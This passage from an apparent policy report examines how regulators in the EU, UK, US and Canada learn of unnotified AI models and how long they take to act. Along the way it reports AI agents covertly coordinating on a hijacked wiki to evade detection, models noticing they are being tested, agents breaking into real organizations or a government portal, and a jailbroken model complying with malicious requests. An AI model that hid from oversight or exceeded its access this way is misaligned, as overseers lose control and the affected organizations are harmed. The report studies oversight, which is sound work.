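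Several authorities acted because of press coverage. In February 2020, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts opened a joint investigation of Clearview, citing media reports. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police at first told the federal commissioner's office that it did not use Clearview, but admitted at the end of February that it did, as journalists were reporting on a leaked list of the company's clients. Sweden's privacy authority also learned from the media that the country's police were using the service, and fined them 2.5 million kronor in February 2021.

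It took much longer for most authorities to reach a decision about the company itself:

| Authority | Decision on Clearview | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (four privacy commissioners) | Found the collection unlawful and recommended that it stop | February 2021 |
| Australia | Ordered it to stop collecting images and delete those it had | October 2021 |
| Italy | Fined it €20 million | February 2022 |
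| United Kingdom | Fined it £7.5 million | May 2022 |
| Greece | Fined it €20 million | July 2022 |
| France | Fined it €20 million | October 2022 |
| Netherlands | Fined it €30.5 million | Announced September 2024 |

The same article was available to the authorities in all seven countries on the same day, but their decisions came between one year and more than four and a half years later. A regulator can learn from an article where to look, but it still has to gather its own evidence and show that its law applies. Showing that the law applied was difficult with an American company that said it served only law enforcement and government clients abroad. In 2023 a British tribunal overturned the UK fine because it thought the case fell outside the regulator's jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025.

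Journalists can persuade insiders to talk and can obtain documents that a company would never publish. But Clearview was unusually easy to trace for a secretive company, because its customers were police forces that had to answer public-records requests. To learn about a model that a developer uses only for its own research, the press would have to rely almost entirely on leaks.

A regulator can't question a newspaper's anonymous sources, and journalists will usually refuse to identify them. But the regulator can put the newspaper's allegations to the company in a formal request. OpenAI made its denials about the wiki to the press, whereas a false answer to the AI Office could lead to a fine.

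Public databases of AI incidents also draw on news reports, and regulators might use them to look for patterns. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs one with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the DseWiki incident to spring 2024. A second entry on the same events, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), gives their start as May 2023. Both years are wrong, and an official who counted entries by year would count the same incident twice.

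The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* is more careful. It describes the agents as "apparently linked to OpenAI", records the company's objection to the word "hacking" and directs readers to the researchers' full investigation. Databases like these are useful for finding cases, but an authority should check the original evidence before relying on a date or total.

### Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

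The AI Act gives a scientific panel of independent experts a formal way to warn the AI Office. The panel has 60 members, whom the Commission appoints for renewable two-year terms. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it may issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground suits a model that its provider should have reported, since the panel would not have to show that the model had harmed anyone.

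An alert must give a point of contact for the provider, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons. It can include information that members gathered themselves. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which reproduces the Commission's rules. With 60 members, that means 31 votes. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw it.

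An alert must name the provider, so the panel could not issue one about most of the sites that Swarmchasers found, because nobody knows which provider to name. The panel could have issued an alert about DseWiki once the researchers had linked the agents to OpenAI, but it would also have had to explain why the incident pointed to a risk at Union level. That is harder to argue about an old wiki than about a model's general ability to evade control.

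After an alert, the Commission may investigate once it has informed the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can request information, evaluate the model or designate it, but it does not have to do any of these, and it can request information without an alert. An alert helps mainly by putting the panel's reasons on record, which makes it harder for the Commission to ignore the matter quietly.

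The European Commission has not announced any qualified alerts. Its page on the panel, updated on November 5, 2026, mentions a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, but no alert. The panel could have issued one without the public knowing, since Article 90 does not require anyone to publish it.

A vote of 31 experts protects providers from alerts based on one member's suspicion, but it takes time to organize. The panel may also find it difficult to get evidence. It can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but it has to justify the request, which it can hardly do for a model it has never heard of. Some members, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, work at organizations that test unreleased models. They may be among the first outsiders to see a worrying capability, but confidentiality agreements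 with developers could prevent them from telling the panel.

The panel could still help researchers who have no formal right to complain about a model. They could send their evidence to a member, who could ask the others to consider an alert. This would work best for a case like DseWiki, where the evidence was public and the main task was to judge what it meant.

### Complaints from companies that build on a model

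Companies that integrate a general-purpose model into their own systems, which the AI Act calls downstream providers, have a formal right to complain to the AI Office. Under Article 89(2), they can allege that the model's provider has violated the Act, for example by supplying poor technical documentation or failing to reduce systemic risks. The complaint must identify the provider, describe the facts and explain which provisions the provider has violated and why. Mondaq notes that a complaint does not itself determine liability, but a well-supported one can give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry and request information.

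A downstream company may notice changes that regulators would miss. Suppose a bank runs the same thousand test questions through its customer-service assistant every night. If the provider replaces the underlying model without saying so, the bank may see the answers change by the next morning. It could also find that the model can now do something its documentation does not mention. The bank would have dated records of both, which are better evidence than most researchers can collect from public websites.

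But it can test only the model it has access to. It would know nothing about a more capable version that the provider's engineers were using, and it may not know how much computing power went into the version it buys.

A downstream company also has commercial reasons to stay silent. It depends on the provider for access, prices and technical support, and replacing the model could mean rebuilding its product. A large customer with several suppliers could complain more easily. Some complaints may come from companies that compete with the provider or are negotiating prices with it. Their evidence may still be accurate, but the AI Office would need to check whether they had left anything out.

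No complaint under Article 89 appears to have become public so far.

### Employees and other insiders

Insiders are the only people outside a developer's management who can routinely know about an unreleased model. They may know when a training run crossed the compute threshold, who is using the model and what its safety tests found. They can also tell a regulator which documents to ask for. In the DseWiki case, insiders claimed that OpenAI had known for weeks, which no outsider could have established with certainty.

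The AI Office opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a model provider. They can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can ask them questions through the channel. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of violations of the AI Act. It prohibits retaliation such as dismissal or demotion, and it covers current and former employees, contractors and job applicants. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, but they don't have to be right or to have told the employer first.

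The directive covers violations of the law, so its protection is least certain where the law is unclear. An employee in Dublin who reported an unnotified model above the compute threshold would have a strong claim to protection. If the same employee reported a model used only internally, the employer could argue that the Act did not cover such models. An employee who reasonably but mistakenly believed that it did should still be protected, but few people would want to test this in court. The directive also works through national laws, which would be difficult to enforce against an employer that dismissed someone in San Francisco.

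California, where most leading developers are based, protects employees through SB 53. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Contracts that prevent such reports are also illegal. The rule on contracts matters because until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, with their vested equity at stake. It dropped these terms after the news site Vox reported on them.

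Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on what the company is doing about it. An employee who sues over retaliation needs to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

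However, the definition of a covered employee includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who saw a colleague's agents misbehaving might not qualify, and neither would a contractor who tested the model. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider group of employees, but only if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of a federal, state or local rule. If no such rule required the company to disclose the incident, they may have no violation to report.

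An OpenAI employee who wanted to tell California about DseWiki could easily have fallen into this gap. Agents exchanging answers on an old wiki posed no obvious danger of mass casualties, and the company may not have violated SB 53. The law also would not have protected the employee for speaking to a journalist, although that was how the public learned that OpenAI had known. The EU directive protects disclosures to the press only in certain cases, such as when an authority has failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger.

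Insiders can be wrong or see only part of what a company knows, and some have grievances. A regulator can therefore ask them for something it can check, such as the name of a model, the date of a test or the title of an internal report. It should then word its request to the company broadly enough that it does not reveal the source. This is hard when only five or six people have seen the document.

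### Complaints from watchdog groups

Watchdog groups compare what companies have promised with what they publish. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI had decided to treat the model as "high" capability in cybersecurity under its framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework required additional safeguards for such a model, to prevent it from acting contrary to instructions, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

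OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model had high cybersecurity capability and could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had no conclusive evidence that this model could do so. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, the complaint appears to have led to no public enforcement action. The state may have investigated and accepted OpenAI's explanation, or it may not have investigated. Only the Attorney General can enforce these parts of SB 53, and the law does not give a complainant the right to a decision.

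The complaint was still useful because it identified a specific sentence in a published framework and a specific model, which an official could check in an afternoon. But the Midas Project could make this argument only because OpenAI had published the framework and its assessment of the model. The group had no comparable documents for DseWiki. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover such events, and called for lawmakers to expand them.

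Privacy groups had more success against Clearview. In May 2021, Privacy International, noyb, Homo Digitalis and the Hermes Center filed coordinated complaints in the UK, France, Austria, Italy and Greece. By May 2023, authorities in all five countries had ruled against the company, and all but Austria had fined it. The British and Italian authorities had already been investigating, so the complaints were not the only cause of these rulings. In Greece, however, Homo Digitalis's complaint led directly to the case, and 14 months later the authority fined Clearview €20 million.

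The groups had advantages over the Midas Project. Clearview had copied photographs of identifiable people, who could ask the company for their data and attach the reply to a complaint. The GDPR also required the authorities to handle those complaints and tell the complainants the outcome. If an unknown agent edits someone's website, that person has no similar right to ask every AI developer whether the agent was theirs.

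## What regulators can monitor for themselves

A regulator that waits for tips hears mostly about companies that journalists, researchers or employees already watch. It can also look for models it wasn't notified about by checking new releases against its records, estimating how much compute a model took to train, collecting data from cloud companies and running tests. Most of these methods work much better on released models than on ones a company keeps to itself.

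### Checking releases against notifications

Developers announce their models because they want customers, and anyone can download open-weight models from public sites. An official at the AI Office could list each month's releases, set aside those obviously too small to require notification, and check whether the developers of the rest have notified the office. The work would take one person a few days a month. Only the office can do this now, because the Commission has not published its list of models with systemic risk.

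A missing name does not prove a violation. One notification may cover several products built on the same pre-training run, and some older models do not have to comply until August 2027. The official would therefore have to ask the provider which training run a product came from. A model the developer never released would not appear in the comparison.

The official also needs a rough idea of each model's training compute, which can be hard to get even for a famous model. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Developers ranked it above GPT-5.6 Sol on a blind coding leaderboard, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, and an official can work out that share from the published files if the weights are open. If Kimi K3 used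 60 billion parameters per token, it would have crossed the EU threshold after about 28 trillion tokens of training, but the official cannot tell from the weights how many tokens Moonshot used.

### Estimating training compute from outside

Outside estimates of training compute are quite accurate when a developer publishes the details. Meta, for example, disclosed that it trained Llama 3 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The resulting estimate is nearly four times the EU threshold, so small errors would not change whether the model exceeds it.

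Many developers publish much less. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, gave neither the model's size nor its training compute. An analyst then has to use the hardware method, and each figure in it may come from a news article, an executive's remark or a comparison with similar models.

Suppose an analyst believes that a developer used around 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for two to three months. Each chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second in a common number format.

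| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Days of training | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Share of peak speed | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.6 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

The high estimate is four times the low one, and the middle estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. The three errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so the true figure is probably closer to the middle than to either end. Even so, the analyst could not say whether the provider had to notify the Commission.

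DeepSeek published both the token count and the chip-hours for its V3 model, so an analyst can estimate the training compute both ways. The token count gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 2.8 million chip-hours, at 40 percent of peak speed, give 4.0 × 10^24, about 20 percent more. But DeepSeek did much of the training in a less precise number format that doubles the chips' peak speed. An analyst who used the faster speed and still assumed 40 percent would get 7.9 × 10^24, more than twice the token-based estimate. All three estimates are below the threshold, so the choice of method would not have mattered here.

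Epoch AI, a research group with a public database of models, considers its best-documented estimates accurate to within a factor of about three and its most speculative ones to within a factor of about thirty, both with 90 percent confidence. With a margin of three, an official could be about 95 percent sure that a model was above the EU threshold only if the estimate was at least 3 × 10^25.

The AI Office does not need that much certainty to ask a question. It could write to the provider of any model whose estimated range of training compute includes 10^25 FLOP, since the provider has the exact records. Some letters would go to companies below the threshold, but that is a minor drawback compared with finding the ones above it. The Office should ask separately about later training and synthetic data, because outsiders rarely know how much compute went into them.

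Satellite images and building permits can help regulators identify the largest data centers, whose buildings and power supplies are easy to see. These sources indicate how many chips a site could hold, but not which model a company is training there. They are of little use for detecting training near the EU threshold, because the 3,100 chips in the earlier example would draw roughly 4 or 5 megawatts with cooling, a small part of a modern data center's supply.

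### Reports from cloud companies

A cloud company can notice a large training run while it is in progress. Many developers rent their chips, and the cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips they rent and for how long. Renting 3,100 chips for 90 days comes to 6.7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, the bill would be about $13 million, and a cloud company would be unlikely to overlook a customer of that size.

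In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report, within 15 days, any transaction they knew could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers, so it would not have revealed an unknown developer in California.

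The department's September 2024 proposal, which would have required quarterly reports on large models, would have partly filled this gap. It would also have covered American companies with computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, including clusters they owned. That is about 100,000 H100 chips, so the rule would have covered only the very largest sites. At 40 percent of its peak speed, such a cluster could reach the EU threshold in under three days.

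The department had not finalized either rule when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had called for both. The January proposal also relied on an order about identifying foreign cloud customers who might be hackers, which Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term. Identity checks could therefore go ahead without Biden's order, but the duty to report AI training came from that order.

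Even a final rule would have had large gaps. Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centers, so no separate cloud company would have reported them. A cloud company also cannot easily tell from a bill whether a customer is training a model or running one for millions of users. Its report would have identified a customer for the regulator to question, but not a model. American cloud companies would have paid for the checks while foreign competitors did not, and customers would have worried about who could see their plans.

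The EU's AI Act places no comparable duty on cloud companies. Reporting only very large rentals, and nothing about their content, would limit the intrusion. Such reporting is the only method here that could reveal an unreleased model without its developer's help.

### Testing models after release

An authority can test a released model without the developer's cooperation, by buying access or downloading the weights. Because tests measure capability directly, the authority could use them to identify a model that is below the compute threshold but capable enough for the Commission to consider designating it.

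In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The center ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights. With a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals), the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The results came out about six weeks after the newest of the three models, which anyone could already download.

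Closed models are harder to assess. Testers see the model with its safeguards on, so a refusal does not show whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or the safeguards are blocking it. The developer can also replace the model behind a product at any time, which makes earlier results less relevant. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, which makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. In Anthropic's own tests in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's output sometimes included remarks that it seemed to be in a test.

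Testing is much better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it never will, because rare behavior is expensive to find. If a model does something dangerous once in every N runs, a tester needs about 3 × N runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Anthropic's models broke into real organizations in about one in 47,000 test runs, so a tester would need about 141,000 runs of the same kind. If each run used a million tokens, at $10 per million, testing one model would cost about $1.4 million.

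### What governments receive before release

Developers frequently give the US center models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. The center's testers can therefore see what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part through a task force the center runs. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

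These agreements are voluntary, and the center had no permanent legal standing at that time, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes. The center also receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The $1.4 million search for rare behavior would use a seventh of the center's annual funding.

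The same article reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Outsiders can therefore no longer judge its work from new reports. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the White House could soften the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

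The UK AI Security Institute also relies on developers' consent, because it has no power to demand a model. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it access for a limited period before release. In its early joint tests with the US center, it examined models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of their safeguards. The institute shares its findings with the developer, which then decides whether to release the model.

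British access can also depend on the US government. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Reuters, October 12, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the Trump administration asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release and then reversed its position. Britain could have done little about such a request, because it has no legal right to the models.

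### The US voluntary tests of August 2026

The White House has a separate program for testing hacking ability. President Trump's June order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring this ability. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the agencies also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". On August 3, a White House official said the tests were final, according to Reuters' *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.

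Developers that don't join the program have no obligations under it. The order asks those that join to help the government determine whether models under development are covered, and to provide access to the ones that are. Some of that access may go to selected "trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The access period of up to 30 days before release is of little use for a model the developer never intends to release, although the request to help determine whether models under development are covered could still apply to it.

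The government can apply its threshold only to models it can test. A developer outside the program could have a model well above the classified threshold without the government, or even the developer, knowing.

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the official who confirmed the framework gave no details of its contents. Reuters was also not told what the government would measure or how it would report results. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Around the start of November, the administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

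There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on published questions, and some questions might help attackers. These reasons do not justify hiding which companies take part or what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Without that information, the public cannot tell whether an untested model is an exception or one of many.

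### Developers that do not take part

Voluntary testing gives regulators almost no direct information about developers that don't take part, and the different arrangements cover different companies. Meta was not among the five companies that had agreements with the US center in May, although it signed the White House's safety accord in September. Microsoft was one of the five but is not on Infosecurity Magazine's list of the accord's signatories. DeepSeek and Moonshot were in neither group. A company's absence from the center's list is not evidence that its models are harmless, since Meta has disclosed a test in which a model reached beyond its intended environment.

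Governments do learn something about nonparticipants indirectly. If the best participating model becomes able to break into well-defended systems, officials know to test for that ability in the next open-weight release from a nonparticipant. The list of participants also shows which developers need more attention from outside. But neither would reveal a powerful model that a nonparticipant was using only internally.

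The EU has struggled to get access even to models from developers it knows well. The Next Web reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had this difficulty with some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the months before the EU's enforcement powers began. The Commission promised a plan for "structured access", and since August 2026 it has also been able to compel an evaluation, but only if it knows the model exists.

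### The UK privacy regulator's supervision of eleven developers

A regulator can also choose companies to examine routinely, without waiting for a notification, a complaint or an offer of access. In 2025 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) began supervising eleven developers of foundation models, which largely overlap with general-purpose models. It selected them based on their likelihood of breaking the law, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data.

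The ICO published its results on October 8, 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026). It had concluded its work on Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, all of which had changed their practices or promised to. It paused its supervision of the eleventh company, X.AI, when it opened a formal investigation into the company's Grok system, and that investigation is still under way.

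The ICO decided what to examine based on information from the developers and its own view of where the law was uncertain. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) lists the topics, including companies' legal grounds for using personal data and people's right to see data about themselves. Some developers could not show that they needed all the personal data they used, or had not explained whether they could have collected their training data differently. Privacy notices contained vague statements, such as that training data "may incidentally include personal data".

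Many developers were not sufficiently aware of whether their training data contained personal data, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. A notification duty could not have given the ICO this information, because the developers did not have it. A regulator that only collects forms would probably have received the same vague statements as in the developers' privacy notices.

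The program reached DeepSeek and Meta, neither of which was among the five developers working with the US center in May. Data protection law applies to any company that handles personal data within its scope, whether or not it volunteers. But the ICO examined how developers used personal data, not whether their models could break into servers. Some of the results are promises that the ICO still has to check. The ICO also acknowledges that current training practices are hard to reconcile with parts of UK data protection law, and has raised this with the government.

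Routine supervision is slow. The companies' products changed during the program, and AI agents became a much bigger concern. The ICO has since asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent agent incidents and the safeguards they had at the time. It also sent enquiries to the UK AI Security Institute, which is sensible because agents can also escape from a government body that tests them.

### Staff, budgets and missing data

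Sector regulators could learn a great deal about AI use by asking the companies they already supervise. If banks must tell their regulator which models they use, the regulator does not have to find every developer. But only 24 percent of financial authorities collect data on AI adoption in their industry, and 43 percent have no plans to start within two years, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. The figures come from a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, published in April 2026, that included 130 central banks and financial authorities.

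The authorities answered the survey between October 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos, so some may have changed their plans. Among the financial companies and AI vendors that took part, 76 percent relied on OpenAI, so a single question to banks about unexpected changes in OpenAI's models would reach many users. A World Bank official said at the launch that authorities in emerging economies often lack the data and skills to use AI themselves, which would make it harder for them to analyze banks' answers.

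Few countries keep track of the AI systems in use. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from a Beijing-based organization, assessed 24 countries on how well they register AI systems, audit them and detect abnormal behavior. It placed each country in one of five tiers:

| Tier | Requirements |
|---|---|
| S | A registration or filing scheme, a searchable public register, a legal duty to keep logs or other auditable records, and evidence since 2024 of both audits and responses to abnormal behavior |
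| A | A registration or filing scheme, a searchable public register, and audits or inspections since 2024 |
| B | A registration or filing scheme and at least one other element from tier S |
| C | At least one element from tier S, or an update to existing registration or auditing arrangements |
| D | None of these |

Only six of the 24 countries reached tier S or A for finding out where people are using AI. Sixteen did so on a related measure, the monitoring of AI risks. This was evidently easier, since a country could reach tier A by giving an official body responsibility for monitoring, publishing a risk report and issuing warnings.

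The tiers are a rough guide to whether a country could find an unnotified model. The researchers used only public information, so a country that monitors AI in secret could get a low rating. A public register of algorithms used by government departments could count toward a high rating even if it lists no frontier models. None of the criteria covers whether officials estimate training compute or can test a model. The criteria also favor countries with public filing lists, such as China.

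The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees when its enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to The Next Web. In May, five members of the European Parliament had warned the Commission that the office's resources did not seem sufficient for its future tasks. If the threshold stays the same and 40 models cross it, the unit will have fewer than one person per model, even before assigning anyone to look for unnotified models.

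## How long regulators take to respond

Regulators have reacted to some AI models within days, but finished dealing with others only after the developer had retired them. The *response delay* between a deployment and a regulator's action is the time the regulator takes to learn of the deployment plus the time it then takes to act.

### Six points on the clock

Up to six dates can serve to measure a delay:

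- first internal use, when the developer's staff start doing real work with the model
- release, to the public or to selected customers
- awareness, when a particular regulator learns of the model or the problem
- the first formal act, such as opening an investigation, sending a written request or issuing guidance
- the first binding measure, such as an order or a fine
- a change in the law, counted from the day the new rule applies

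Either of the first two can count as the deployment, and any of the last three as the action:

response delay = (awareness − deployment) + (action − awareness)

The total time from deployment to response doesn't depend on when the regulator became aware, but that date determines the remedy. A regulator that learned late needs better information, while one that learned early and acted late needs staff, powers or a faster procedure. Services Australia took 84 days to learn that OpenAI's agent had entered its portal. The time to learn is negative if a developer briefs officials before release.

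A figure for the delay means little unless the writer says which two of these dates it runs between. Canada's privacy commissioner announced an investigation of ChatGPT 125 days after its release and published the findings 1,128 days after that. The delay was about four months from release to announcement, three years from announcement to findings, and nearly three and a half years from release to findings. Counting from first internal use instead of release would lengthen the delay, by six months in the case of GPT-4.

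### Seven cases

The days in this table run from the date in the second column.

| Case | Clock starts | First formal act | First binding measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | November 30, 2022 (release) | March 30, 2023 (120 days) | Same order |
| ChatGPT, Canada | November 30, 2022 (release) | April 4, 2023 (125 days) | None by May 6, 2026, when the findings came out (1,253 days) |
| DeepSeek, Italy | January 20, 2025 (release of its R1 model) | January 28, 2025 (8 days) | January 30, 2025 (10 days) |
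| Grok's sexualized images, UK | December 25, 2025 (start of an early study) | January 12, 2026 (18 days) | None by October 14, 2026 (293 days) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Canada | April 7, 2026 (announcement) | April 29, 2026 (22 days) | None known |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US | June 9, 2026 (release) | June 12, 2026 (3 days) | Same order |
| Hugging Face breach, EU | July 11, 2026 (start of breach) | By October 17, 2026 (at most 98 days) | None by December 4, 2026 |

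The fastest measure was a US export-control order that made Anthropic suspend access to two models. The Commerce Department lifted it on June 30, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The slowest first formal act was in Canada, where the privacy commissioner took 125 days to announce an investigation of ChatGPT. Constantin reported that the AI Office was looking into the Hugging Face breach by mid-October. On December 4, formal proceedings were still only expected, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026).

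These cases cannot show how long regulators typically take. Only three of the seven include a binding measure, and regulators took an average of 44 days in those three. That average makes regulators look fast because it leaves out every case that was still open or had ended without an order. Two of the three measures also came from the same Italian privacy authority.

Statisticians can correct for unfinished cases if they have a complete list, but the table has only seven well-known cases. Journalists tend to cover a case when the harm is easy to see or a regulator has already acted, and both make a short delay more likely. Famous developers also have good lawyers, which makes a long delay more likely. The typical delay could therefore be longer or shorter than these cases suggest. The table also cannot include a model that no regulator ever learned of, however long its developer has used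 it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited it to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. A company official said in Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) that Anthropic had briefed senior US officials on what the model could do in both attack and defense before anyone outside the company received it. The officials included staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

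Financial authorities responded within days of the announcement. By April 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had called the heads of major banks to an urgent meeting. Insider.gr's *ΒοΕ* reported that the Bank of Canada also met banks that Friday. On April 12, the Financial Times reported that the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury were in talks with the National Cyber Security Centre about weaknesses in critical systems. Reuters' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* reported that they planned to brief banks, insurers and exchanges within two weeks.

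Britain could also draw on its own tests. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

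The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The model failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, although it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts rather than the industrial ones.

On April 15, eight days after the announcement, two British ministers told businesses in an open letter that the model was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any the institute had tested before. On the same day, a source said that supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB) were gathering information and would ask banks how well they had prepared. Reuters' *ECB to quiz bankers about new Anthropic model risks, source says* reported that they would ask in their regular conversations with bank staff, without calling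 a special meeting of chief executives. By August 5 the ECB wanted the chief executives of top banks to set out their plans, according to *ECB wants top bank CEOs to set out plans* (Hodge, 2026). The ECB thus took about a week to prepare questions and up to four months to ask chief executives for plans.

Some of the response was not public at first. On April 29, Canada's banking regulator emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of banks and insurers, warning that models such as Mythos left them much less time to fix flaws. The public learned of the email on July 13, when Reuters obtained a partly redacted copy through an access-to-information request (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). Anyone using public information to measure the regulator's response time in June would have missed its first written warning.

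Access to the model came much later than warnings about it. By mid-May, about 40 organizations, most of them American, had access, and Anthropic had agreed not to distribute the model more widely after a request from the White House. The company had agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and securities regulators from the G20 countries. Andrew Bailey, the board's chair and governor of the Bank of England, had asked for the briefing, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026). The agreement to brief the board became public 41 days after the model's announcement.

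European authorities complained that they could not judge the risk for themselves. By May 7 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access to its Mythos model. According to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the company had to be transparent and that the issue was less about access than about the EU's laws on such risks. On May 11, OpenAI offered the EU its own new hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted every institution to have Mythos, partly so that banks could compete on equal terms, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată*.

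CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* reported that on June 1 the Commission was still discussing "potential future access", with the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as the likely recipient. The EU got access to a model by September 10, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Mythos Preview had been out for five months by then, so the headline's three months must start later, perhaps with the June release of its successor, Mythos 5.

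This delay arose mainly because the Commission had no power to compel an evaluation until August 2 and the White House did not want the model to spread. The Commission had asked within a month. Bank supervisors could do some of their work without access, since they needed only a general idea of the danger to tell banks to install updates faster. But finding out which of a bank's own systems were exposed required running the model on them. The warnings to banks did not bind Anthropic, because financial regulators supervise the banks and not the developer.

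### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from December 25 to January 1. It found that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly.

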